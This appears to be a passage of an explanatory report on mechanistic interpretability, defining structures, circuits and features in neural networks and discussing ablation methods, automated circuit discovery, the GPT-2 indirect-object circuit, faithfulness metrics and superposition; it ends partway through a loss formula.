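# Structure and function in neural networks: what counts as an internal structure when it need not be an isolated circuit

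## A working definition of structure in a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic, using numbers set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. People design the arithmetic and the training procedure, but not the computations the network learns to perform, and for large networks they mostly do not know what those computations are. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour in terms of these internal computations.

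Researchers say that neural networks contain structures that perform functions, such as recalling a fact or copying a name from earlier in a text. The best-known kind is the circuit, a subgraph of the network that carries out a particular task. A broader definition would include any pattern that achieves some function, even one that runs through the whole network and can't be isolated.

### What a network is made of

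The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they change with the input. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives the values 3 and 1 computes 2×3 − 1×1 = 5. It then applies a fixed nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, which leaves 5. If it receives 1 and 4 instead, the sum is −2, so its activation is 0. A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same values, and a network is a stack of layers in which each layer passes its activations to the next.

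A layer of a thousand neurons produces a thousand activations, which together define a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as "neuron 12 up, neuron 40 down by half as much". Directions often track a property of the input better than any single neuron does. A feature is a property that the network represents, whether as a direction or in some other way. Many researchers suspect that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

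Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. That list is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's work as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

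Here h is the stream as it enters the layer. Attn is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads. Each head scores the token positions available to it, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and brings in a weighted average of information from those positions. For example, a head at the second "the" in "the cat sat where the" might bring in information about "cat". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Each step adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals its starting values plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks so far.

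A computational graph represents a network's operations as nodes, with edges that carry values between them. Whoever draws it chooses whether a node is a layer, a head, a neuron or a feature, and each choice gives a different graph of the same network. In a transformer, a head can also use what any component in any earlier layer wrote to the shared stream. The wiring alone therefore does not divide the network into regions.

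### Probing, ablation and patching

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that an experimenter can record every weight and activation in a neural network. They attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity rather than hidden information. Interpretability researchers therefore still need methods for working out what the weights and activations do, and they rely mostly on three.

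Probing means training a small model to predict some variable from a network's activations. For example, we might train a simple classifier to tell from the activations at layer 5 whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where information is present but not used. Language models can encode linguistic properties that their training task never required. In human vision, experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

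Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its value with an uninformative one such as zero or an average, to see what changes. For example, researchers might zero the output of one attention head and check whether the model can still complete a name that appeared earlier. Unlike probing alone, ablation provides evidence about causes, but its results can be misleading. When researchers ablate attention heads, later components can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. This self-repair makes a component look less important than it was. Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a song region stopped the singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had also disturbed the circuits downstream.

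Patching means replacing a component's value in one run with its value from another run. For example, an experimenter can run a model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", replace one layer's activations with those from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The inserted values are realistic in the sense that the network produced them for some input, but the results still depend on which second input the experimenter picks and how they score the change.

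An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. It also shows this only for the cases the experimenter tested. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. For instance, an attention head that matters for completing names in English prose may do nothing on computer code.

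### The definition and its five terms

In this report, a structure is a pattern in a network's weights, activations or computations that performs one or more functions, whether or not it can be separated from the rest of the network.

"Pattern" is deliberately loose, with no limit on size or location. It can be a group of weights, a direction in activation space, or a sequence of steps that recurs across inputs. "Achieves" is stricter, because the pattern has to help bring the result about. If a probe can accurately read plurality from a direction but nothing later in the network uses that direction, the direction achieves nothing. "Function" is the hardest of the five terms, because philosophers and biologists use it in several senses, and a pattern may have a function in only some of them. "One or more" allows a single pattern to have two functions, so finding one doesn't rule out another.

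Under the last term of the definition, a structure need not be isolated. An isolated structure is one that an engineer could remove without harming anything else, and that would keep working without the rest of the network. Isolation comes in degrees, and the definition does not require any.

This definition is a proposal, since researchers do not share a settled usage. The nearest published wording is in a footnote in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, by the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024). They define a functionally relevant component as any unit or structure that serves to achieve a specific function within a system, and they expressly include distributed representations. Their definition covers components, though, not structure in general.

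*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) defines structure differently, using an approach from physics and biology in which researchers expose a system to many stimuli, measure many observables, and look for groups that vary together. Biologists find gene modules this way. The paper applies the approach to a small transformer with 16 attention heads, measuring how each head's weights affect the prediction of many individual tokens. It identifies the familiar machinery for continuing repeated sequences, as well as an unfamiliar cluster connected with runs of spaces and line breaks. The paper calls this reasoning guilt by association. Varying together is good evidence that some heads share a job, but it isn't enough to meet the working definition, which also requires the heads to achieve something.

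Researchers also use "circuit" and "feature" inconsistently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines circuits as subgraphs that implement specific algorithmic functions, and says that circuit analysis aims to find minimal ones. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) uses the term for any structured collection of neurons, heads, features or weights whose combined activity implements a recognisable sub-computation, which is close to the working definition of a structure. The meaning of "feature" varies even more. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits among its meanings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add that people use it both for a part of the model and for the thing in the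 world which that part represents, so it could mean either a curve detector or the curve itself.

### Three things called "structure"

Some of the confusion arises simply because "structure" can mean three different things. It can mean the architecture that the designers chose, which includes the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, how they connect, and which nonlinear function they apply. It can mean the organisation that training produced in the weights. Or it can mean the geometry of the activations, which is the shape of the cloud of points they form as the network processes different inputs.

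The working definition concerns the learned organisation and the geometry of activations. The architecture is visible in the source code, but it reveals little about what the network learned. In classical statistics, architecture and learned organisation were hardly distinct. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observe in *You Are What You Eat* that a small statistical model has the structure its makers give it, whereas a large network starts out unorganised and acquires structure as it trains. A performance score does not reveal the learned organisation either because, as they stress, two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

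Learned organisation is easy to confuse with activation geometry because the weights shape the activations, but the geometry also depends on the inputs and can change while the weights stay fixed. For example, activations from a set of news articles may separate into clear groups that disappear when poems are added.

Architecture still affects where a pattern is likely to lie. Inside an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons natural units to examine. The residual stream has no preferred set of axes, so Barez and colleagues expect features there to lie along arbitrary directions. Searching neuron by neuron therefore makes some sense in an MLP block, but much less in the residual stream.

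### What a bad definition would cost

Suppose a network keeps track of two quantities, *a* and *b*, using two neurons. One neuron holds *a* + *b* and the other holds *a* − *b*. The sum of the two neurons is 2*a* and their difference is 2*b*, so each quantity can be removed without affecting the other. For example, if *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the neurons' values are 4 and 2. Subtracting their average from each leaves 1 and −1. The sum is now 0, so *a* is gone, but the difference is still 2, so *b* is unchanged. The two quantities are stored separately, but along directions at an angle to the axes of the individual neurons. Someone who searches neuron by neuron will conclude that the network has no separate store for *a*, because deleting either neuron loses both quantities.

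Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found much the same thing in trained networks. They trained recurrent networks, which process an input step by step while carrying an internal state forward, on eleven tasks from cognitive science. They compared two tasks with no computational requirements in common. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it must report which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. They tested for double dissociation, a standard from the study of brain damage. It requires that knocking out one part impairs the first task and spares the second, and that knocking out another part does the reverse.

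To look beyond single neurons, they learned a matrix that converts the network's internal state into three blocks of numbers, one for each of the two tasks and one for everything else. They trained it so that each task's block alone held enough information to perform that task. Then they set a block to zero at every time step, converted back to the original neurons and measured accuracy on both tasks. In networks built with the softplus nonlinearity, even sorting whole neurons into two groups worked, with a dissociation score of 0.59. In networks built with tanh, the same sorting scored 0.00, and the best sorting found by a search scored only 0.08. Letting the matrix rotate the space raised the score to 0.37, and a more general linear map raised it to 0.47.

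More general matrices have more freedom to fit, so their scores deserve some suspicion. However, Saha and colleagues ran the ablations on held-out data, and in the softplus networks the general map scored slightly lower than the rotation (0.70 against 0.73), so extra freedom does not automatically raise the score. A more serious limitation is that training the matrix required the correct answers to both tasks, which makes the method less useful when nobody has a list of the functions inside a network. Even the most general of these methods can only find separable parts, so a function that shares its directions with others could score near zero even though the network uses it.

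The tanh networks visibly performed both tasks, so nobody would have concluded that they lacked the two skills. The danger is with abilities that a network has not displayed. Barez and colleagues say that verifying the absence of a capability is one of the purposes for which mechanistic analysis is most needed, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. If an analyst looks only for separable subgraphs and finds none, the result supports the claim that the network has no separable part for X, but it would be a mistake, possibly a serious one, to conclude that the network cannot do X.

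A definition that admits any pattern is too broad, because a large network contains so many patterns that a determined researcher can find one to suit almost any hypothesis. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis too. A researcher who finds an informative neuron should check whether the population carries the same computation without it, and one who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons would be enough. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The working definition is compatible with that view because it does not require each network to have a single correct inventory of structures.

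### An equally general unit: the "inout"

An earlier, more general proposal defined an "inout" as any set of parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers) that produces a learned mapping from inputs to outputs. A neuron, a group of neurons, and the entire network are all inouts, so inouts can nest inside one another. An inout can also be smaller than a neuron. If a neuron in an image model responds to cars through some of its inputs and to cats' legs through others, each set of inputs, with its weights, can count as a separate inout.

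The idea has the advantage that it doesn't treat the neuron as a special unit, but almost everything in a network counts as an inout. The proposal acknowledges that some groupings are more useful to think about than others, and it offers two ways to narrow the field. A valuable inout has to lie on a path from the network's input to its output and improve the output as measured by the training objective. A representational inout has to have an output that stands for one distinct range of variation. But suppose that five inputs can each set off the same neuron in different situations. The neuron could have five meanings or one meaning with five triggers, and the mapping from inputs to output is the same in both cases. Telling which it is requires knowing what the rest of the network does with the signal. The proposal also came without a practical test, because its measurements depended on software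 that did not yet exist.

The working definition of structure is wider than that of an inout because it also covers patterns in activations, which are not sets of parameters. It is narrower because it requires a function, whereas a group of weights needs only a learned mapping to qualify as an inout. Only this requirement can exclude groups of weights that qualify as inouts. Without tests for "achieves" and "function" that a pattern can fail, nearly as much will count as a structure as counts as an inout.

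## What a circuit is and what it requires beyond a structure

The current use of "circuit" comes from work on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted edges between them in the original network. The features are neurons or directions, and edges connect features in adjacent layers. In one circuit, which detects curves, a neuron that responds to a curve at a particular angle takes most of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights are positive for earlier detectors that match the curve's direction at each point and negative for detectors with the opposite orientation. Olah and colleagues inferred this procedure from the weights, then set weights by hand and got a curve detector that behaved much like the trained one.

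Their definition doesn't mention a task. Later layers use the curve detectors to find circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, and the circuit isn't tied to any one of these. The definition also doesn't require a circuit to keep working without the rest of the network. Two years later, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah argued that splitting a network into understandable features makes interpretation possible, while modularity only makes it easier.

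The definition tightened when researchers turned to language models. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their nodes are whole attention heads, which they acknowledge are coarser than features. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe circuits as groups of components that closely replicate the full model's performance on a fine-grained task. They cite the 2020 essay for this, although it has no such requirement. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, add that a circuit is the minimal subgraph responsible for its task. Their formal version is looser because it omits both the task and minimality. For a network drawn as a graph G = (V, E), with nodes V and edges E, a circuit is any C = (V_C, E_C) with V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E that captures a coherent computational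 process.

### Mechanisms and circuits

Barez and colleagues define two terms where many papers use one:

- A mechanism is the organisation of a model's activations, their representational units, or the transformations applied to them, that together produce a particular behaviour.
- A circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph. Its nodes are components or representational units such as features, and its edges carry information between them.

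On one account, a circuit is one common way to describe a mechanism among several. In the 1990s, researchers sorted the internal states of recurrent networks into groups and described each network as a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each symbol. For example, a network that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s might have an "even" state and an "odd" state. Every neuron could take part in both, so neither state would be a subgraph of the network, but the automaton would still describe how the network gets its answer.

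This sense of mechanism is close to the working definition of a structure. The main difference is that a mechanism produces a behaviour, while a structure achieves a function, which might be a small internal task with no behaviour of its own. Other senses are narrower. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka start from the definition given by the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in which a mechanism performs its function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some researchers call an explanation mechanistic only if it gives a complete causal pathway from input to output, a standard that most early work in the field would not meet.

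### How researchers find a circuit

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described the procedure earlier researchers had followed by hand for finding circuits and automated its most laborious part. One of their test cases comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, which continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with 18 or a higher number.

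The researcher first chooses the task and a score. Here the score is the probability the model gives to endings above 17, minus the probability it gives to the rest. The researcher then writes contrasting prompts, which keep the form of the sentence but remove the information the task depends on. For example, a start year ending in 01 rules out almost no ending. The researcher must also decide what counts as a node. Conmy and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges when the nodes are heads and MLP blocks and each component has an edge to every later one that can read its output.

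Then the researcher scores the edges. To score one edge, they patch it with its value from the contrasting prompt. If M is the task score, the importance of edge e is

s(e) = M(model) − M(model with e replaced)

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, combines scoring with pruning. It starts at the output and works backwards, trying to delete each edge in turn. Let G be the full graph and H what remains of it. The algorithm measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the predictions of G and H. It deletes an edge e if

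D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence is currently 0.02. If deleting an edge raises the divergence to 0.03, the edge goes. If deleting the next edge would raise it from 0.03 to 0.40, that edge stays. Because the rule compares each deletion only with the step before, many small losses can add up.

Finally, the researcher tests the remainder, H, alone by setting every edge outside it to its value from the contrasting prompt, so that information specific to the original prompt can travel only through H. On the year task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and recovered all five types of component in their circuit. It did less well elsewhere. The results depended heavily on the choice of contrasting prompts, and in one case on the order in which the algorithm tried the edges.

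ACDC is also slow, because it needs a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching estimates all the scores from two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes how sensitive M is to each edge's value h:

s(e) ≈ ∂M/∂h × (h on the original prompt − h on the contrasting prompt)

This method assumes that an edge's effect is linear, so it can miss effects that appear only when several edges change together. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. Barez and colleagues report that these methods usually find sparser circuits, but that the results vary with random choices and training settings.

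### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Here, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F(X) is the average score on the task when everything outside X is ablated. The circuit without the nodes in K is written C∖K.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small.

Completeness requires them to stay close under further damage. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.

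Minimality requires each node v in C to have a large effect on F when some set K of the other nodes in C is removed, meaning that |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Faithfulness isn't enough, because a faithful circuit can omit a backup mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, and scores 1 if either works and 0 otherwise. C₁ alone scores 1, so it is perfectly faithful. But if we remove C₁ from both the proposed circuit and the model, the circuit is empty and scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 1. This gap of 1 shows that C₁ is incomplete. The two chains together are complete. They are also minimal, because deleting a node from C₁ lowers the score from 1 to 0 once K, here all of C₂, has been removed, even though the same deletion changes nothing while C₂ is intact.

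Researchers use these terms differently. Barez and colleagues note that many papers call a circuit faithful only if it is necessary (the behaviour degrades without it) and sufficient (the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour). In their own framework, completeness is the share of the behaviour that the circuit explains.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-studied circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A model can solve this task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other.

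They scored the model by its logits, the raw scores it gives possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit for the correct name exceeded the logit for the repeated name by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model preferred the correct name to the repeated one in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a testbed, reports accuracy of about 80%, probably because the 99.3% figure is based on comparing only the two names, when the model might prefer another word.

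Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads in seven classes. The table uses the sentence about Mary and John.

| Class of heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | the token after the first "John" | copy information about "John" to that token |
| Duplicate-token | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and write its position to the residual stream |
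| Induction | the second "John" | supply the same position by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | the last token | make the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | the last token | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | the last token | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | the last token | take over if the name movers fail |

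Separate experiments supported several of these roles. Wang and colleagues tested whether name movers copy names in general by passing the representations of names directly through each head's output weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Replacing the signal from the duplicate-token and induction heads with one for a different position reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore pass on the position of the first "John" and almost nothing about which name it is.

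The circuit did well on faithfulness. When every head outside it was replaced by its average output over prompts containing three unrelated names, the circuit still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46. Every head in the circuit also passed the minimality test, though some barely passed, changing the logit difference by about 1% of its original value.

The circuit's weak point was completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. When they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, the gap between the two was small. But a search that chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible found a set with a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The model must therefore have used something outside the circuit.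 A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1 but did worse on the random and whole-class tests. Both circuits did about equally badly under the targeted search.

### How far the scores depend on the test

The 87% figure depends on details of the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then varied the test on the indirect-object circuit. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Ablating at every token position, rather than only those the circuit leaves out, lowered it. Replacing activations with values from a single contrasting prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, but the difference was statistically significant only when whole heads were ablated.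 Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so ablating edges at specific positions tests their hypothesis most closely. The median score on that test was well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after taking the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score on their data. Scores on individual prompts also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model much better on average than on a typical prompt.

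Some of these choices have a right answer, since a circuit made of edges should be tested on edges. Others change the question. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers whose weights come from a compiler, so the true algorithm is known. One model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with the one from another input changes nothing, so the edge seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zero breaks the model. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the search, all three search algorithms they tested recovered it perfectly. The circuit for a set of prompts therefore depends on the kind of ablation the researcher chooses. For the indirect-object task, ablating with zeros would include the components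 that decide a name should come next, while ablating with averages would leave that decision in place.

### Which conditions belong to the definition

A circuit must satisfy as many as four conditions that the working definition of structure doesn't impose: its graph is fixed, each part of the network is either in it or not, it performs a single task, and it can run apart from the rest of the network.

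Every version of the definition requires a fixed graph, because it defines a circuit as a subgraph, but it doesn't specify which graph to use. Olah and colleagues connected only adjacent layers, while Conmy and colleagues also allowed edges that skip layers. The choice of nodes matters just as much. In the earlier two-neuron example, the quantity *a* has its own node only if the graph uses directions as nodes.

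The definition also makes membership yes-or-no, since a subgraph either contains an edge or doesn't. But membership is based on measurements that vary by degree, with a cutoff that depends on the method. A different threshold τ gives a different circuit, and a head with a 1% effect could reasonably be included or left out. In the forum thread *What is a circuit?*, one person replied "Generally, not crisp" when asked how crisp circuits are in practice.

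In 2020, the definition of a circuit did not require a single task. Researchers then began every search with a dataset for one behaviour, so whatever they found was a circuit for that behaviour, and most later definitions include this restriction. Conmy and colleagues defend it on practical grounds, saying that a vague behaviour would yield a mixture of circuits that is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues now distinguish task-level circuits, which researchers find over a whole dataset, from query-level circuits, which explain the response to a single prompt. In both kinds, the parts can also have other functions. For instance, the induction heads in the indirect-object circuit also continue repeated sequences in other texts.

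Running a circuit in isolation is part of the method for studying circuits, not part of the definition, although Saphra and Wiegreffe's wording suggests otherwise. Barez and colleagues require only that the parts of a circuit jointly contribute to a computation or behaviour, and they treat sufficiency as something to test afterwards. They also report that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Few published circuits would therefore qualify if the definition required full sufficiency.

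The test is also easier than "running apart" suggests. When Wang and colleagues ran their 26 heads "alone", they left all the MLP blocks in place, and the model can't do the task if every MLP block after the first is knocked out. They also replaced the outputs of the ablated heads with averages, which preserve facts common to all the prompts, such as that a name should come next. The experiment shows that, within a working transformer, the 26 heads carry most of the information about *which* name to output. They could not identify indirect objects on their own.

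So a pattern can still be a circuit in the 2020 sense if it serves many tasks or can't run on its own. If it doesn't correspond to any set of nodes and edges in the chosen graph, it isn't a circuit in any of these senses, though it may still be a structure.

### The case for the narrow notion

Because the requirements are strict, a claim about a circuit can fail in definite ways, as the indirect-object circuit did on completeness. Such a claim also yields predictions. Olah and colleagues point out that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to say what will change if they edit its weights. Wang and colleagues predicted that if the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the *other* name as well should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the prompts, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When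 the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit, but the vaguer claim that a pattern somehow contributes to naming people would have predicted much less. The sensitivity to ablation that Miller and colleagues found makes a faithfulness score weaker evidence on its own, but it is a reason to state the ablation with the claim so that others can check it.

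A computer can also search over a fixed set of edges. Researchers can compare search methods on a common benchmark, and several groups have built on ACDC's approach. Automated explanations of what each part does are harder to check. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit, lists heads "reported for GPT-2-small", and mistakenly credits Anthropic with the work, which came from Redwood Research and Berkeley. An AI system can evidently give a passable account of a famous circuit from its training data, so famous circuits are poor tests of whether it can discover new ones.

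The definition of a circuit allows nodes other than heads and neurons, despite a common complaint that circuits tie the analyst to these, which may be the wrong units. Since 2020, researchers have learned to find other nodes automatically. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a candidate feature and counts as a single node even if it spreads over many neurons, as features would if networks store them in superposition. A cross-layer transcoder instead uses sparse features to imitate the computations of the MLP blocks. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.

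Barez and colleagues describe a tool called Circuit Tracer that swaps a model's MLP blocks for such a transcoder and draws a graph of the active features for a single prompt. The strength of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = Σ z · (r · J w)

where z is how active the source is, w is what it writes at a given layer per unit of activity, J describes how that change travels to the target's layer, and r is the direction the target reads. The sum runs over the layers from the source's up to the one before the target's. If the source has an activity of 2, and each unit adds 0.3 to the target's input through one layer and 0.1 through another, the edge has a strength of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

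The nodes in such a graph are much easier to label than whole MLP blocks, but there can be so many nodes that researchers have to prune or cluster them to understand the graph. The transcoder only approximates the blocks it replaces, so a circuit found in the substitute may miss part of what the original model does. Circuit Tracer also holds attention patterns fixed to keep the edges simple. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads act by changing the attention patterns of the name movers, so a graph of this kind would leave out the step that most needs explaining.

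## Spread-out structures and what isolation means

Isolation is a different property from location and needs its own measure. A structure that spans many components may be removable without damaging the rest of the network, while one in a single neuron may not be.

### Measuring isolation

Suppose we list some structures in a network and the function that each one performs. We then remove the structures one at a time and record the damage in a table, where

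A(i, j) = the harm to function j when we remove structure i

In terms of this table, the earlier definition of an isolated structure sets two conditions:

- A(i, i) is large, and the other entries in row i are close to zero.
- Structure i works alone, meaning that function i survives when we remove all the other structures on the list.

The table also shows *how* isolated a structure is. For example, suppose removing one structure lowers a model's score on French translation by 60 points and its score on arithmetic by 1. Translation accounts for 60/61 of the total drop, or 98%. If arithmetic fell by 30 points instead, translation's share would be 67%, and the structure would be much less isolated.

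A structure can meet one condition without the other. If structure 2 relies on the output of structure 1, removing structure 2 may harm only function 2, but structure 2 can't work alone. A structure with a backup can work alone, but removing it may harm no function because the backup still works.

The entries also depend on how we build the table. An ablation could impair a function that we forgot to list, and we wouldn't notice. The kind of ablation matters as much here as it does for circuits, but the choice of which parts to remove matters most.

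### Two quantities in two neurons

Take the earlier network with one neuron for a sum and one for a difference, and rescale it so that it copies two inputs to two outputs:

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = x₁ and y₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 = x₂

If we set h₁ to zero, y₁ becomes (x₁ − x₂)/2 and y₂ becomes (x₂ − x₁)/2, so both outputs are wrong. If we instead subtract the neurons' average from each, as before, we remove only the direction (1, 1)/√2, so y₁ is always 0 and y₂ still equals x₂.

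The table below gives the average squared error in each output, assuming that the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

| What we remove | Harm to copying x₁ | Harm to copying x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron h₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neuron h₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | 1 | 0 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | 0 | 1 |

Unlike the neurons, each direction also works on its own. If we keep only the direction (1, 1)/√2, the network still copies x₁ perfectly. If we keep only the neuron h₁, both outputs equal (x₁ + x₂)/2.

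Isolation therefore depends on the basis, the set of directions we use as axes, and it changes smoothly as we rotate the basis. If we remove a direction at an angle θ to the one that carries x₁, the two harms are cos²θ and sin²θ. An error of 10 degrees gives 0.97 and 0.03, which is nearly as good as the right answer. The neurons are 45 degrees off, which gives 0.5 and 0.5, the worst possible result.

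Nothing in this network makes the neurons the right axes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If a layer's activations are multiplied by any invertible matrix M, and the weights that read them by M⁻¹, the network behaves exactly as before, but its neurons now carry different mixtures. The argument fails where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, because M would then change the behaviour. Elhage and colleagues call the neurons in such a layer a privileged basis. Features are somewhat more likely to line up with the neurons in such a layer, but they often don't.

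### Three features in two dimensions

Now suppose that a network must store three features in two neurons. It gives each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The activations are h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. To read feature i, the network takes the dot product of h with wᵢ and applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

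yᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h)

If only feature 2 is active, with a value of 1, then h = w₂. The reading for feature 2 is 1. The dot products for the other two features are −1/2, which ReLU turns into 0. The network has stored three features in two dimensions and can read any one of them perfectly if the others are off.

Removing a feature is harder. To delete feature 1's direction, we set the first neuron to zero. If only feature 2 is active, this lowers its reading from 1 to 0.75. By symmetry, the table of effects has 1 in every diagonal entry and 0.25 everywhere else.

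We could repair that damage by multiplying the remaining activations by 4/3, but this fails when features 2 and 3 are both active. In that case h = w₂ + w₃ = −w₁, which lies along the direction we want to delete. Features 2 and 3 each have a reading of 0.5 before the deletion and 0 afterwards, and no rescaling can restore them. Every linear method of removal has the same problem, because any linear operation that sends w₁ to zero also sends w₂ + w₃ to zero, so no basis isolates all three features.

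This arrangement is superposition. By Elhage and colleagues' exact definition, a network that represents features along directions exhibits superposition if WᵀW is not invertible, where W is the matrix whose columns are those directions. In the triangle, WᵀW maps (1, 1, 1) to zero, so when all three features are equally active, their contributions cancel and the network's representation is the same as when none is active.

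### Why training produces superposition

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

This is the triangle network with an added bias b. It had two dimensions in which to store five features of varying importance. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

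The explanation is a trade-off between storing more features and keeping them from interfering. Without the ReLU, the loss is roughly

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

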